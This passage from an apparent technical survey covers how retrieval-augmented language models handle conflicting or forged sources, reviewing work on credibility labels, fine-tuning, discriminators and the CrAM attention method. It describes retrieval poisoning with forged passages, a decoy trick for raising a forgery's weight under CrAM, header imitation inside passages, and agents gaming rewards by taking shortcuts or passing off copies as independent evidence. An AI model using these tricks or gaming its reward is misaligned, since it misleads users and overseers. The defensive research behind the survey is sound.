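The facts were invented, so no answer was right and the ranking doesn't measure accuracy. It is a default that a builder's own labels may agree with, as when a ministry's statement is labeled "high", or have to overcome, as when a careful blogger who contradicts the ministry gets the same label. Schuster and colleagues point out that people do not always rank institutions first either. In a 1951 study, Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

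Asking a model which of two sources it finds more credible does not reliably predict which one it will favour when answering questions. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models stated a significant preference opposite to the one they showed in their answers.

### Showing the same passage twice

Schuster and colleagues then paired one government table with a conflicting version from social media, the kind of source that models had trusted least. They added support for the social media version in three ways and measured how much the average preference changed.

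| Support for the social media version | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.90 |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.04 |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.17 |

In the first two cases, all 13 models switched to the social media version. In the third, they stayed with the government version. Repeating the text therefore had a large effect even without a new supporter, while adding a supporter without repeating the text had little effect. Repeating an unsourced table also reversed most preferences for a sourced one.

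This matters for RAG because search results often contain several copies of one report.

The researchers tried to correct the problem by instructing the models to first identify the sources behind each option and assess their credibility. The instruction ended with "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This moved the models back towards the government version, and it worked better against repetition by one account than against two separate accounts. But only the largest Llama model returned fully to its original preferences. One likely reason is that the models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out the assessment. Fine-tuning removed much more of the effect, as the next section describes.

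Deleting the duplicate would have solved the problem in these experiments. Schuster and colleagues note that real collections are harder to handle, because articles repeat a claim in different words and it matters which sources the copies came from.

### Judging a source and acting on the judgment

Fictional sources leave open whether models can use what they know about real ones. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested this with 132 real news sites, using a reliability score that merges several expert rating lists. They ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Each trial had the same steps:

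1. The model answers a question with a number, such as Angola's ratio of pupils to teachers in 1984.
2. The prompt names a site and attributes an answer to it. This answer is the true value multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers record how far its number moved.

The researchers paired sites with claims at random, so a reliable site was no more likely to be right. They tested only whether models shifted more in response to reliable sites. The size of the shift had a correlation of about 0.03 with a site's reliability, where 0 means no relation, and 0.07 with its popularity.

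The first figure probably understates the response a little, because it mixes questions whose answers differ enormously in size. The researchers also compared pairs of trials that used the same question and the same true or false value. The model moved its answer further for the more reliable site in 51–52% of these pairs, counting ties as half, which is barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Newer models were no better at taking source reliability into account. GPT-5 kept a correct first answer 92% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5, but its correlation with reliability was 0.032, below GPT-4o's 0.06. Presenting the claim as a search result also made no difference in a smaller test on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. A later section describes forecasting models that ignore publisher labels.

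A model can fail here because it misjudges the site's reliability or because it doesn't apply its judgment. To separate these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted the model to rate the site from 0 to 1 before answering again, and to change its answer more for reliable sites.

| Comparison, with the rating prompt | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's rating of a site and the expert score | 0.41 |
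| Size of the change and the expert score | 0.089 |
| Size of the change and the model's own rating | 0.46 |

The models' ratings were moderately accurate, and their answers followed those ratings moderately well. If these steps were independent, one would expect the change to correlate with the expert score at roughly 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19. The actual correlation was less than half that, so the answers seem to have followed the inaccurate part of the ratings more than the accurate part. Fame could be one cause.

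The 0.46 may also be too high. The models received the claim before they rated the site, so an implausible number in the claim could have both lowered the rating and made the models less likely to change their answers.

Replacing a publisher's name with a score would therefore solve only part of the problem. The rating prompt is an easy improvement that roughly tripled the correlation, though the correlation was very small to begin with. A prompt that described the task as Bayesian updating (adjusting a belief in proportion to the strength of the evidence) also raised the correlation, but it made models give up correct answers more often.

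### Stated accuracy and expert titles

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, stated a source's reliability in the prompt. They used multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages, and told each model that "a source that is correct N% of the time" had chosen a particular wrong option. They counted how often the model switched to that option on questions it had answered correctly without the hint. In another version, the hint came from "a subject expert". The models answered without extended reasoning.

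| Model | 20% correct | 50% correct | 90% correct | Subject expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

Gemma responded strongly to the stated accuracy, and Claude responded less strongly. GPT-5.4 and Qwen hardly responded to it. GPT-5.4 seldom followed the source at any stated accuracy, whereas Qwen followed it more than a quarter of the time even when the prompt gave its accuracy as 20%. This kind of score would have almost no effect on a system built on Qwen.

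The words "a subject expert" influenced every model more than a stated accuracy of 90% did. A title in a label can therefore outweigh the accuracy figure next to it, even though anyone can claim a title.

Following a source that is right 90% of the time is often reasonable, so a high figure in the 90% column is not necessarily a fault. Suppose a source answers a four-option question correctly with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. Its choice should multiply the odds of the chosen option by 3r/(1 − r). This factor is 27 for r = 0.9 and 1 for r = 0.25, where the source is only guessing. Below 0.25, the choice should count against the option.

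*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) compared small reasoning models with this rule. Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B moved substantially towards the option the source named even when the prompt said the source was 25% accurate, and even when it said 0%, which rules that option out. But they moved away from the option when the prompt stated directly that it was not the answer. Explicit warnings not to trust a quoted excerpt reduced its influence but did not eliminate it.

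These models are very small, and the hints in both studies were assertions without a supporting passage. If larger models behave similarly with passages, a "low credibility" label would reduce a passage's influence without eliminating it, so a passage that should have no influence would have to be left out of the prompt.

### CONFACT: adding a description of the publisher

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) presents CONFACT, the dataset that most directly tests labels on real conflicting web pages. One claim in the dataset is that Paul Pogba retired from international football over remarks by President Macron. A Mehr News Agency page supports the claim, while a BBC page reports that Pogba called the story fake. Media Bias/Fact Check rates Mehr as untrustworthy.

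The researchers turned 3,180 fact-checked claims into yes/no questions. They saved the top ten Google results for each question and had GPT-4 decide whether each page supported or refuted the claim. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 claims, and human annotators confirmed a conflict for 287 of these. The annotators also rated as trustworthy about 70% of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check flags as unreliable.

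Most of the claims are false, so always answering "No" would be right for 80% of the larger set and 82% of the smaller one, which makes accuracy a weak guide. The researchers also report macro F1, the average of the separate F1 scores for the "Yes" and "No" questions. Always answering "No" gets only about 45% on this measure.

Llama-3.1, Qwen-2 and Mistral each answered from the five most relevant paragraphs. A majority vote over separate answers from each paragraph was almost the same as always answering "No", with an F1 of 49% on the smaller set. Without information about publishers, GPT-4o had no clear advantage over the three open models.

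Ge and colleagues then added information about each publisher from Media Bias/Fact Check. They used it in three places:

- **Before ranking**, they removed pages from publishers with low credibility.
- **During ranking**, they added a multiple of a credibility score to each paragraph's relevance score.
- **In the prompt**, they placed a written description of the publisher next to each paragraph.

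On the smaller set, removing pages changed F1 by less than a point for every model. Adding credibility to the ranking lowered F1 by 1 to 6 points, probably because the most credible publisher often lacked the paragraph that answered the question. Descriptions in the prompt usually helped. The table gives F1 on the smaller set without and with the descriptions, for three kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2 | Mistral |
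|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 63.8% → 66.5% | 67.8% → 68.1% | 67.9% → 69.8% |
| Reason first, then answer | 65.5% → 66.1% | 64.3% → 67.8% | 68.0% → 72.4% |
| Disregard misleading or unreliable text | 57.9% → 58.3% | 70.0% → 67.4% | 71.2% → 69.2% |

Adding descriptions improved scores in seven of the nine comparisons. The average gain was 1.6 points with direct answers and 2.8 with reasoning. The explicit instruction to ignore unreliable text did slightly worse with descriptions than without. Ge and colleagues report a 10-point gain in F1 for Llama-3.1 on the larger set, but the largest gain between matching prompts on that set is 3.2 points. Still, the descriptions are the only one of the three uses that helped with any consistency.

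Many publishers had no entry on Media Bias/Fact Check, so the researchers also tried filling the gaps with descriptions that a language model wrote from search results, using Schlichtkrull's method described earlier. This had no clear advantage over leaving the gaps. It raised Llama-3.1's F1 on the smaller set from 66.5% to 68.1% with direct answers, but lowered it from 66.1% to 61.2% with reasoning.

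The length of the labelled passages mattered more than any of this. When the prompt held five single sentences instead of five paragraphs, with direct answers and the publisher descriptions in place, F1 fell by 9 points for Llama-3.1 and 6 for Qwen-2. Using ten paragraphs instead of five made little difference. A label seems to help little if its passage is too short to show what the publisher was claiming.

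The researchers also gave 20 of the claims to four people who work in language research. They scored 49.5% without source descriptions, 50.3% with descriptions from Media Bias/Fact Check and 48.5% when generated descriptions replaced missing ones. There are too few answers to distinguish these scores. The participants often answered "unsure", so the conflicts are hard for people too.

### A format to start from

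No experiment has tested all of these choices together, but the results above support a header of this kind on each paragraph-length passage:

- Publisher: Mehr News Agency
- Credibility: low (rated untrustworthy by Media Bias/Fact Check)
- Text: Paul Pogba has reportedly quit international football.

Three credibility levels are enough for most models. The rating should not reflect relevance, so that "low" always means low credibility. The reason in brackets can be a single phrase. If several publishers carry the same report, the system should print the text once and list each publisher and its rating above it. The system has to write the header itself, because text inside a passage can imitate a header.

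The instruction should tell the model to list each answer the passages support, with the publishers behind it, before choosing one. It should also tell the model to count copies of the same report as a single source and to let the user know when only low-rated passages support an answer.

To check whether the model uses the labels, a builder can write about 100 questions on invented facts, so that the model can't answer from memory, and give each one two passages that disagree. The model answers every question twice, once with passage A rated high and B rated low, and once with the ratings swapped. The labels' effect is the share of questions on which the model follows A when A is rated high, minus the share when A is rated low. If it follows A on 70 questions when A is rated high and 40 when A is rated low, the effect is 30 points. A model that ignores the labels would score about zero.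 If 25 answers change between runs for unrelated reasons, chance can produce a difference of about 10 points in either direction, so a smaller difference is weak evidence that the model uses the labels.

Passage A should come first in half of the questions and passage B in the other half. A further run with the low-rated passage printed twice shows whether repetition overrides the label. The builder needs to repeat the test whenever the model changes, because Gemma and Qwen reacted very differently to the same sentence about a source's accuracy.

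## Training a model to discount low-credibility passages

A prompt can only draw on whatever response to labels a model already has, while fine-tuning can change that response.

### CAG's recipe

Question-answering datasets rarely include credibility labels, so Pan and colleagues devised a way to add them to existing ones:

1. **Label the text.** They split the passages into whole documents and single sentences, so that the model would see labels on both. A retriever called SPLADE scored how well each piece matched the question, and the scores sorted the pieces into high, medium and low credibility.
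2. **Write explanations.** GPT-3.5 received the question, the labelled passages and the correct answer. It wrote an explanation that reached this answer and took the labels into account.
3. **Fine-tune.** The explanations replaced the original answers, and the model trained on them for three epochs (passes through the data). The loss was the usual one for language models, which is lower when the model gives each word of the explanation a higher probability.

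GPT-3.5 handled credibility labels poorly itself, but because it was given the answer, it only had to justify a conclusion rather than choose between passages. If the retriever gave a low label to the passage containing the answer, GPT-3.5 still had to reach that answer, so such examples may teach a model that labels can be wrong. Pan and colleagues don't report how many such examples there were.

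The paper reports about 15,000 training examples, but its appendix table adds up to 27,440. Without the 12,552 from PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the total is 14,888, so the training may not have used all of PubMedQA.

The training labels measured relevance, not trust in a source, so CAG learned that a passage with a high label is likely to contain the answer. This fits the benchmark, where a high label requires both relevance and a good source. It would fit less well in a system that rates only publishers, because an off-topic article from an excellent newspaper would also get a high label.

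### How much the training added

Pan and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B. As a control, they also fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on the same data with the original answers and no labels. The table shows exact-match scores, with three quarters of the polluted-news passages forged.

| Model and prompt | HotpotQA | 2WikiMHQA | MuSiQue | Outdated news | Polluted news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
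| LLaMA-2-7B, labels | 0.376 | 0.176 | 0.140 | 0.486 | 0.213 |
| Control, labels | 0.372 | 0.334 | 0.204 | 0.589 | 0.383 |
| Control, reranked without labels | 0.348 | 0.448 | 0.276 | 0.720 | 0.344 |
| CAG-7B, labels | 0.509 | 0.578 | 0.340 | 0.826 | 0.442 |
| CAG-13B, labels | 0.514 | 0.604 | 0.408 | 0.829 | 0.483 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, labels | 0.274 | 0.268 | 0.102 | 0.679 | 0.315 |
| CAG-mistral-7B, labels | 0.502 | 0.540 | 0.384 | 0.835 | 0.613 |

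On the first four sets, CAG-7B beat the control's better score by 6 to 14 points. Its lead was much smaller on polluted news, the set closest to the problem of false sources. Pan and colleagues give the control's score with labels as 0.383 in one table and about 0.42 in another, so CAG-7B led by 2 to 6 points on 480 questions. When half or two thirds of the passages were forged, the control scored slightly higher than CAG-7B (0.481 against 0.473, and 0.477 against 0.465).

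CAG-mistral-7B did far better than Mistral-7B-Instruct with the same labels, scoring 0.613 against 0.315. But the comparison did not include a Mistral model fine-tuned without labels. In the LLaMA comparison, fine-tuning without labels produced most of the gain on polluted news, so some of Mistral's gain probably came from fine-tuning itself.

Unlike CAG, the control was trained with neither labels nor explanations. Writing out the reasoning helps with multi-step questions whether or not the passages have labels. Longer outputs are also more likely to contain the listed answer, which is all that exact match requires here. On ASQA, CAG-7B's answers averaged 94 words, while the control's averaged between 3 and 24. A control fine-tuned on explanations without labels would have separated the effect of the labels from that of the explanations.

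The gain from ideal labels is better evidence that CAG uses its labels. With them, CAG-7B's exact match rose from 0.340 to 0.626 on MuSiQue and from 0.562 to 0.698 on 2WikiMHQA, though it hardly changed on ASQA. These gains are hard to attribute to reasoning or length, because the same model answered both times.

### Learning to spot altered passages

CAG needs someone else to supply the labels, whereas an earlier approach trains the model to recognise false passages itself. *Why So Gullible?* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) adds a discriminator to FiD, a model whose encoder reads each passage separately alongside the question and whose decoder writes an answer from all the encoder's outputs. The discriminator is a single-layer network that uses the encoder's output to predict whether someone has altered a passage.

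The discriminator and the question-answering model trained together, on the sum of three losses:

- The answer loss is minus the log of the probability that the decoder gives the correct answer.
- The classification loss penalises wrong predictions about each passage. If the discriminator gives an altered passage a 90% chance of being altered, the loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. If it gives 10%, the loss is 2.30.
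- The contrastive loss compares a question's altered passages with all its passages, so that the more numerous genuine ones don't dominate the training.

Joint training should make the encoder's output indicate whether a passage has been altered, so the decoder can give altered passages less influence.

A program made false passages by replacing the correct answer with a random name of the same kind, such as replacing Michael Jordan with Kobe Bryant. The researchers also added the discriminator's verdicts to GPT-3.5's prompt. The table gives exact-match scores on the Natural Questions test set, with five passages per question.

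| Share of passages altered | FiD | FiD with discriminator | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with the discriminator's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.2% | 53.2% | 56.3% |
| 15% | 47.7% | 51.8% | 45.0% | 49.2% |
| 25% | 40.0% | 45.6% | 37.8% | 41.6% |
| 35% | 30.6% | 36.4% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

The discriminator recovered four to six points at each level of alteration, a small part of the loss. With 35% of the passages altered, GPT-3.5 did worse with the discriminator's verdicts than from memory alone (36.8%).

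Missed alterations explain some of this. When a quarter of the passages were altered, 96% of the passages the discriminator flagged were altered ones, but it missed 35% of the altered passages. GPT-3.5 did much worse when prompted to find them. Only 32% of the passages it flagged were altered, barely above the 25% expected from flagging at random.

Swapping a name can leave obvious clues, such as a founder whose surname no longer matches his wife's. The researchers therefore built a second test, MacNoise, in which GPT-4 rewrote the passages, and trained the discriminator on similar rewrites by GPT-3.5. The discriminator still caught 63–69% of the false passages with a precision of at least 96%. FiD's exact-match score on 256 questions from Natural Questions rose by only one or two points. On TriviaQA, which the discriminator hadn't trained on, it rose by 5 to 12 points.

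The discriminator may achieve its high precision by detecting machine writing rather than falsehood. In MacNoise, a language model wrote the altered passages but not the others, so signs of machine writing would be enough to tell them apart. A detector that relies on such signs would flag an accurate machine-written summary and miss a false passage written by a person. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that machine-generated data can contain artefacts. They also found that handling both swapped names and rewritten passages required training on both.

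### Teaching a model to ignore repetition

Training can also address a narrower fault described in the previous section: models switch to a less trusted source when its text appears twice. Schuster and colleagues, who found this fault, addressed it with distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities. The teacher was a frozen copy of Gemma-3-4B. The student was the same model with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model's fixed weights.

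Each training example had two versions. Prompt U showed two conflicting tables once each, and prompt R repeated one of them. The loss was

L = 0.2 × KL(teacher on U, student on U) + 0.8 × KL(teacher on U, student on R).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The first term keeps the student's preferences unchanged when nothing is repeated. The second trains the student to answer the prompt with repetition the way the teacher answers the one without it.

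Suppose the teacher assigns the government's answer a probability of 60% on prompt U. On prompt R, where the social media table appears twice, the student assigns it 30%. The divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7), or about 0.19. Weighted by 0.8, it adds 0.15 to the loss. Training reduces this loss by moving the student's probability back towards 60%.

The researchers trained the model on 1,275 examples about 12 fictional people, places and other entities, with only newspapers and private individuals as sources. They then trained it for 200 more steps on the first term alone to restore its original preferences. The test used 361 other entities and the two source types left out of training, governments and social media accounts. All results are in percentage points.

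| Sources in conflict | Preference for government, before → after | Shift caused by repetition, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Government and no source | 29.6 → 21.5 | 45.9 → 9.55 |
| Government and social media | 3.4 → 9.1 | 33.2 → 7.2 |

The main result, in the first row, is that training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% and kept 72.5% of the original preference for government sources. Repetition reversed the preference in both rows before training but in neither afterwards, although the margin over social media was only about two points.

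These results combine the training with an instruction to assess the sources' credibility, so they can't be attributed to the training alone. The repeated tables were also identical, and Schuster and colleagues say they don't know whether the method carries over to more realistic conflicts. In those conflicts, some of the articles that make the same claim may confirm it independently, and a model shouldn't learn to ignore that confirmation.

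### Rewards and preference data

Fine-tuning on written examples requires someone to produce good outputs first. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Several recent projects use GRPO, which compares the model's answers to the same question with one another.

*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) reports that search agents rewarded only for correct final answers learned to take shortcuts, finding an answer from the last few parts of a question without checking the other conditions. Adding rewards for cited evidence led a 30-billion-parameter agent to cite more web pages and meet more of the researchers' criteria.

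In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) designed a reward for how well an answer uses its sources. They began with 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had passed a correctness check. Of these, 85 cited supporting sources that were not independent, and another 32 ignored a conflict between sources.

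Their scoring system checks up to six things in order and stops at the first failure:

1. The main claim cites a relevant document.
2. At least two documents support it.
3. The supporting documents have independent origins.
4. The answer notices any conflict among the sources.
5. It says which sources disagree, or, if there is no conflict, doesn't overstate the agreement.
6. When sources conflict, it weighs their authority, their dates and whether they are consistent.

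An answer's score is the number of the check it failed, or 7 if it passed them all. The reward is (score − 1)/6, so an answer that fails check 3 by counting three copies of one report as separate evidence gets 2/6.

Scoring every answer with a large model would be expensive, so Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to do it. They first trained it to imitate a larger model's written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning against known verdicts. The share of test cases it scored exactly right rose from 38.3% to 83.9%. They then trained Qwen3-8B to write answers from fixed sets of search results, using Qwen3-4B's scores as the only reward. Qwen3-8B's average score on 512 questions, as judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro, rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers scoring 5 or more rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

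Much of this gain came from adding citations. The number of answers that failed the first check fell from 186 to 20. Among answers that passed the first two checks, the average score rose only from 4.16 to 4.34. This comparison may understate the improvement, since the newly passing answers may have been to harder questions, but it suggests the model learned to cite several documents much faster than it learned to weigh them.

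The reward also doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. Zhao and colleagues left out correctness to isolate the use of evidence, and their main results don't include accuracy. A model could also raise its score by presenting copies as independent sources whenever the scorer fails to notice. To prepare for this, they identified the questions on which no honest answer could score above 3.

*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) assumes that a source label should affect a fact-checking model's confidence and its decision to search further, while the text should decide the verdict. It compares two ways of reducing how often Qwen3-4B changes a confident verdict when a program swaps the high and low labels. One added rewards for responding to source trust appropriately. The other, trust-swap augmentation, kept the ordinary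 reward but trained on each claim twice, once with its labels swapped and the correct verdict unchanged.

The extra rewards made no detectable difference. Augmentation lowered the rate of changed verdicts from 8.9% to 7.8% in the main test, and accuracy stayed about the same (62.3% against 61.7%). The reduction was significant in four of six settings, but in none with Qwen3-8B. It came from fewer changes to or from "not enough information", while reversals between "supports" and "refutes" did not decrease. Reinforcement learning without special measures increased the 8B model's reliance on labels, as a later section describes.

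Using preference data takes less compute than scoring fresh answers throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely than the worse one. The method in *Optimizing Knowledge Integration in Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Self-Selection* (2025) pairs each question's correct answer with several incorrect ones to teach the model to choose among answers drawn from different knowledge sources. The pairs are based on correctness, regardless of who published a passage.

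According to *RPO* (2025), ordinary DPO has a weakness when retrieved text conflicts with what the model knows, because it limits how far the model can move from its starting point. A model with a strong tendency to believe every passage has a long way to move, so correcting it may require a different objective, not just more preference pairs.

### Data, labels and cost

| Method | Training material | Work involved | Needed when answering |
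|---|---|---|---|
| CAG | About 15,000 to 27,000 labelled examples | A GPT-3.5 explanation for each example, then three epochs on A100 GPUs | A label on each passage |
| Discriminator | Questions with some passages deliberately altered | Joint training of the answering model and discriminator | The passages alone |
| Distillation | 1,275 pairs of prompts | Under an hour on one older GPU | Source names and the credibility instruction |
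| Evidence reward | 17,477 examples for the scorer, then separate questions | Training two models, with the scorer judging every answer | Passages with authority levels and dates |
| Trust-swap augmentation | 311 claims, most of them twice | 25 steps, with eight answers per version of each claim | A label on each passage |

A reasoning prompt is worth testing before any of these training methods, because it was enough for ChatGPT to match CAG-7B on polluted news. Most of the training experiments used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and nobody has shown that the gains carry over to the strongest models of late 2026. Training makes more sense for a small open-weight model that has to run cheaply or on the builder's own machines.

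Labels should mean the same thing in training as in use. A builder who plans to show the model publisher ratings should train it on publisher ratings and include reputable but irrelevant passages. Some training labels should also be wrong, at about the rate expected in practice, with the correct answer left unchanged. If every high-rated passage in training is true, the model can learn to ignore the others. Su and colleagues' training data had a similar fault, since the correct verdict was "refutes" for every claim with a low-rated source.

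Examples of conflict between sources have to be constructed because ordinary data contains too few. When Zhao and colleagues collected a model's natural answers, they got 2,636 examples for the first check but only 72 for the check on attributing a disagreement. Using constructed, balanced data instead raised the scorer's accuracy by 12.6 points for the 4B model and 20.2 points for the 8B model. The test set should include types of source and forgery that the training set lacks, because a model can learn to recognize one generator's forgeries and still miss another's.

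### Obeying labels instead of weighing evidence

The test at the end of the previous section swaps the credibility labels on two passages about an invented fact. The model has no other basis for choosing between them, so a large change in the answers is a good result. After training, the builder also needs to swap the labels on questions that can be answered from the text alone. If many answers still change, the model has learned to follow the labels even when the text should determine the answer.

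Three kinds of test question would help:

- **A single passage.** One clear passage answers the question, and nothing contradicts it. Changing its label from high to low may add a warning to the answer, but the stated fact should stay the same.
- **An empty favourite.** The high-rated passage is on topic but lacks the answer, and the low-rated one contains it. The model should give that answer and mention the weak source, without inventing one from the high-rated passage.
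- **A visible error.** The high-rated passage says a company has 40 employees, then lists 25 in one office and 30 in its only other one. The low-rated passage says 55. The model should notice that 25 and 30 make 55.

Testing the model on the questions before and after training shows whether the training caused the problem. CAG may be prone to it, since Pan and colleagues suggest using their labels for more than truth, such as to favour a company's private files over a public database or to match a user's interests. A model that follows any such ranking is useful for personalisation, but it will also follow a wrong one.

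If too many answers change, the builder can add copies of similar questions to the training data, with the labels swapped and the correct answer unchanged. These copies should cover only questions that the text can settle. When two passages conflict and only their labels give a reason to prefer one, training the model to ignore the labels would leave it no basis for choosing.

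## Changing attention weights according to credibility

When a prompt labels passages by credibility, the model determines how much a low rating affects its output, even after fine-tuning. Developers running an open-weight model can control this effect directly by reducing the model's attention to doubtful passages. The main method of this kind is CrAM (credibility-aware attention modification), from Deng and colleagues.

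### How CrAM changes attention

A language model is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads that compute attention separately. Llama3-8B has 1,024 heads. For each token, a head computes a raw score z for that token and every earlier one. The softmax function replaces each z with eᶻ and divides by the total, which gives attention weights that sum to one. The head then uses these weights to average the information from the tokens.

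CrAM first rescales the credibility scores of the passages retrieved for the question:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

CrAM scales the passages' credibility scores so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0. Each token takes the score of its passage, and tokens in the question and instructions get 1. In selected attention heads, CrAM multiplies each attention weight by the score of the token it applies to, then divides by the new total so that the weights sum to 1 again.

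Suppose three passages have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The highest and lowest differ by 0.5, so the rescaled scores are 1, 0.8 and 0.

| Part of the prompt | Attention before | Rescaled score | Product | Attention after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Passage scored 0.9 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Passage scored 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Passage scored 0.4 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

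The products add up to 0.66, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The passage scored 0.8 ends up with more attention than it had at the start because the lowest-scored passage now gets none.

CrAM does this for every token in the prompt, so it also changes how the model processes the passages before it starts to answer.

### What the rescaling does to similar scores

The formula depends only on where a score lies between the lowest and highest in the set. This gives some odd results, which the next table compares with those of a simpler rule that divides each score by the highest.

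| Credibility scores | CrAM's rescaling | Divided by the highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | 1, 0.8, 0 | 1, 0.89, 0.44 |
| 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 | 1, 0.6, 0 | 1, 0.98, 0.95 |
| 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.10 | 1, 0.98, 0.94, 0 | 1, 0.98, 0.95, 0.11 |
| 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.75, 0.5 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | undefined (0/0) | 1, 1, 1 |

In the second row, CrAM gives a passage that scored 0.90 a weight of 0 because the other two scored slightly higher. Adding a passage with a very low score, as in the third row, restores the 0.90 passage to almost full weight. An attacker could exploit this by adding an obviously false decoy. If a forgery scores 0.5 next to passages at 0.9 and 0.8, CrAM gives it a weight of 0, but a decoy that scores 0.1 raises that weight to 0.5.

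In the fourth row every passage is poor, but both rules still give the best one full weight, so neither can make a model ignore everything it has retrieved. Using the raw scores, if they already run from 0 to 1, would come closer to this, because the question and instructions would then outweigh all the passages.

The code needs a special case for the last row and for a search that returns a single passage. The natural choice is to set every value to 1, which makes the method the same as plain RAG.

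### Choosing the heads

Heads do different jobs, so Deng and colleagues change only those that seem to matter for repeating misinformation. They adapted a technique called causal tracing, which disturbs one part of a model at a time and measures the effect on its output:

1. Give the model a question with one false passage and several true ones. Record the probability P₀ that it produces the wrong answer the false passage supports.
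2. Apply the reweighting in one head only, with a score of 0 for the false passage and 1 for the rest. Record the new probability P₁.
3. The head's effect is P₀ − P₁. Average this over 100 examples.
4. Rank the heads by average effect, and use another 100 examples to decide how many from the top of the list to change.

If reweighting a head lowers the probability of the wrong answer from 0.60 to 0.55, its effect is 0.05. If the probability rises to 0.62 instead, the effect is −0.02, so reweighting it does harm.

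Most heads in Llama3-8B had an effect close to zero. Exact match fell sharply when the researchers changed almost none or almost all of the heads, and varied little in between. They tried changing up to twice as many heads as had a positive effect. Their plot for Llama3-8B on Natural Questions marks 559 and 894 heads, a ratio of 1.6, so the "influential" heads were probably most of the model. The selection may have helped mainly by leaving out about 130 heads where reweighting makes the wrong answer more likely.

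### The main experiment

The test used 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. As in the first section, each question came with four Wikipedia passages and one false news-style passage written by GPT-3.5. The researchers ran the test first with ideal scores, then with scores from 0 to 10 that GPT-3.5 gave each passage from its own knowledge. GPT-3.5's scores had an AUC of 0.80, so a false passage outscored a true one about one time in five. The table gives exact match in percent.

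| Method | Qwen1.5-7B, NQ | Qwen1.5-7B, TriviaQA | Llama2-13B, NQ | Llama2-13B, TriviaQA | Llama3-8B, NQ | Llama3-8B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 7.2 | 28.0 | 20.3 | 50.4 | 20.6 | 55.7 |
| Four true passages only | 27.6 | 55.3 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 33.1 | 64.3 |
| **With the false passage:** | | | | | | |
| Plain RAG | 10.5 | 25.0 | 11.9 | 28.0 | 16.0 | 36.8 |
| Ideal scores in the prompt | 12.2 | 27.4 | 12.5 | 23.1 | 29.9 | 53.5 |
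| CrAM, ideal scores | 29.1 | 52.9 | 33.6 | 59.9 | 36.9 | 64.4 |
| GPT-3.5's scores in the prompt | 12.5 | 29.7 | 11.2 | 20.5 | 24.2 | 49.5 |
| Low scorers excluded, GPT-3.5's scores | 21.6 | 49.5 | 23.7 | 54.4 | 26.6 | 57.7 |
| CrAM, GPT-3.5's scores | 23.1 | 52.1 | 25.1 | 56.2 | 30.7 | 62.2 |

For Llama3-8B on TriviaQA, the false passage cut exact match from 64.3% to 36.8%. With ideal scores, putting them in the prompt raised it to 53.5%, and CrAM raised it to 64.4%. With GPT-3.5's scores, putting them in the prompt gave 49.5%, simple exclusion gave 57.7% and CrAM gave 62.2%. Scores in the prompt had little effect on the other two models, so CrAM's lead over that method was much larger for them.

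Deng and colleagues did not run exclusion with ideal scores, but it would leave only the four true passages, which is the second row of the table. CrAM with ideal scores did 1.5 to 4.7 points better than that row on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA it was level for Llama3-8B and about 2.5 points worse for the other models. Some of the lead on Natural Questions comes from correct answers leaking through the false passages, which a later section covers. A builder with perfect scores would therefore gain little by using CrAM instead of a filter.

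The case for CrAM rests on its results with estimated credibility scores. With these scores, excluding low-scoring passages sometimes removes true ones, and CrAM beat exclusion in all six comparisons, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. Chance could explain a gap of one or two points on 1,000 questions, but it is less likely to explain a lead in all six comparisons.

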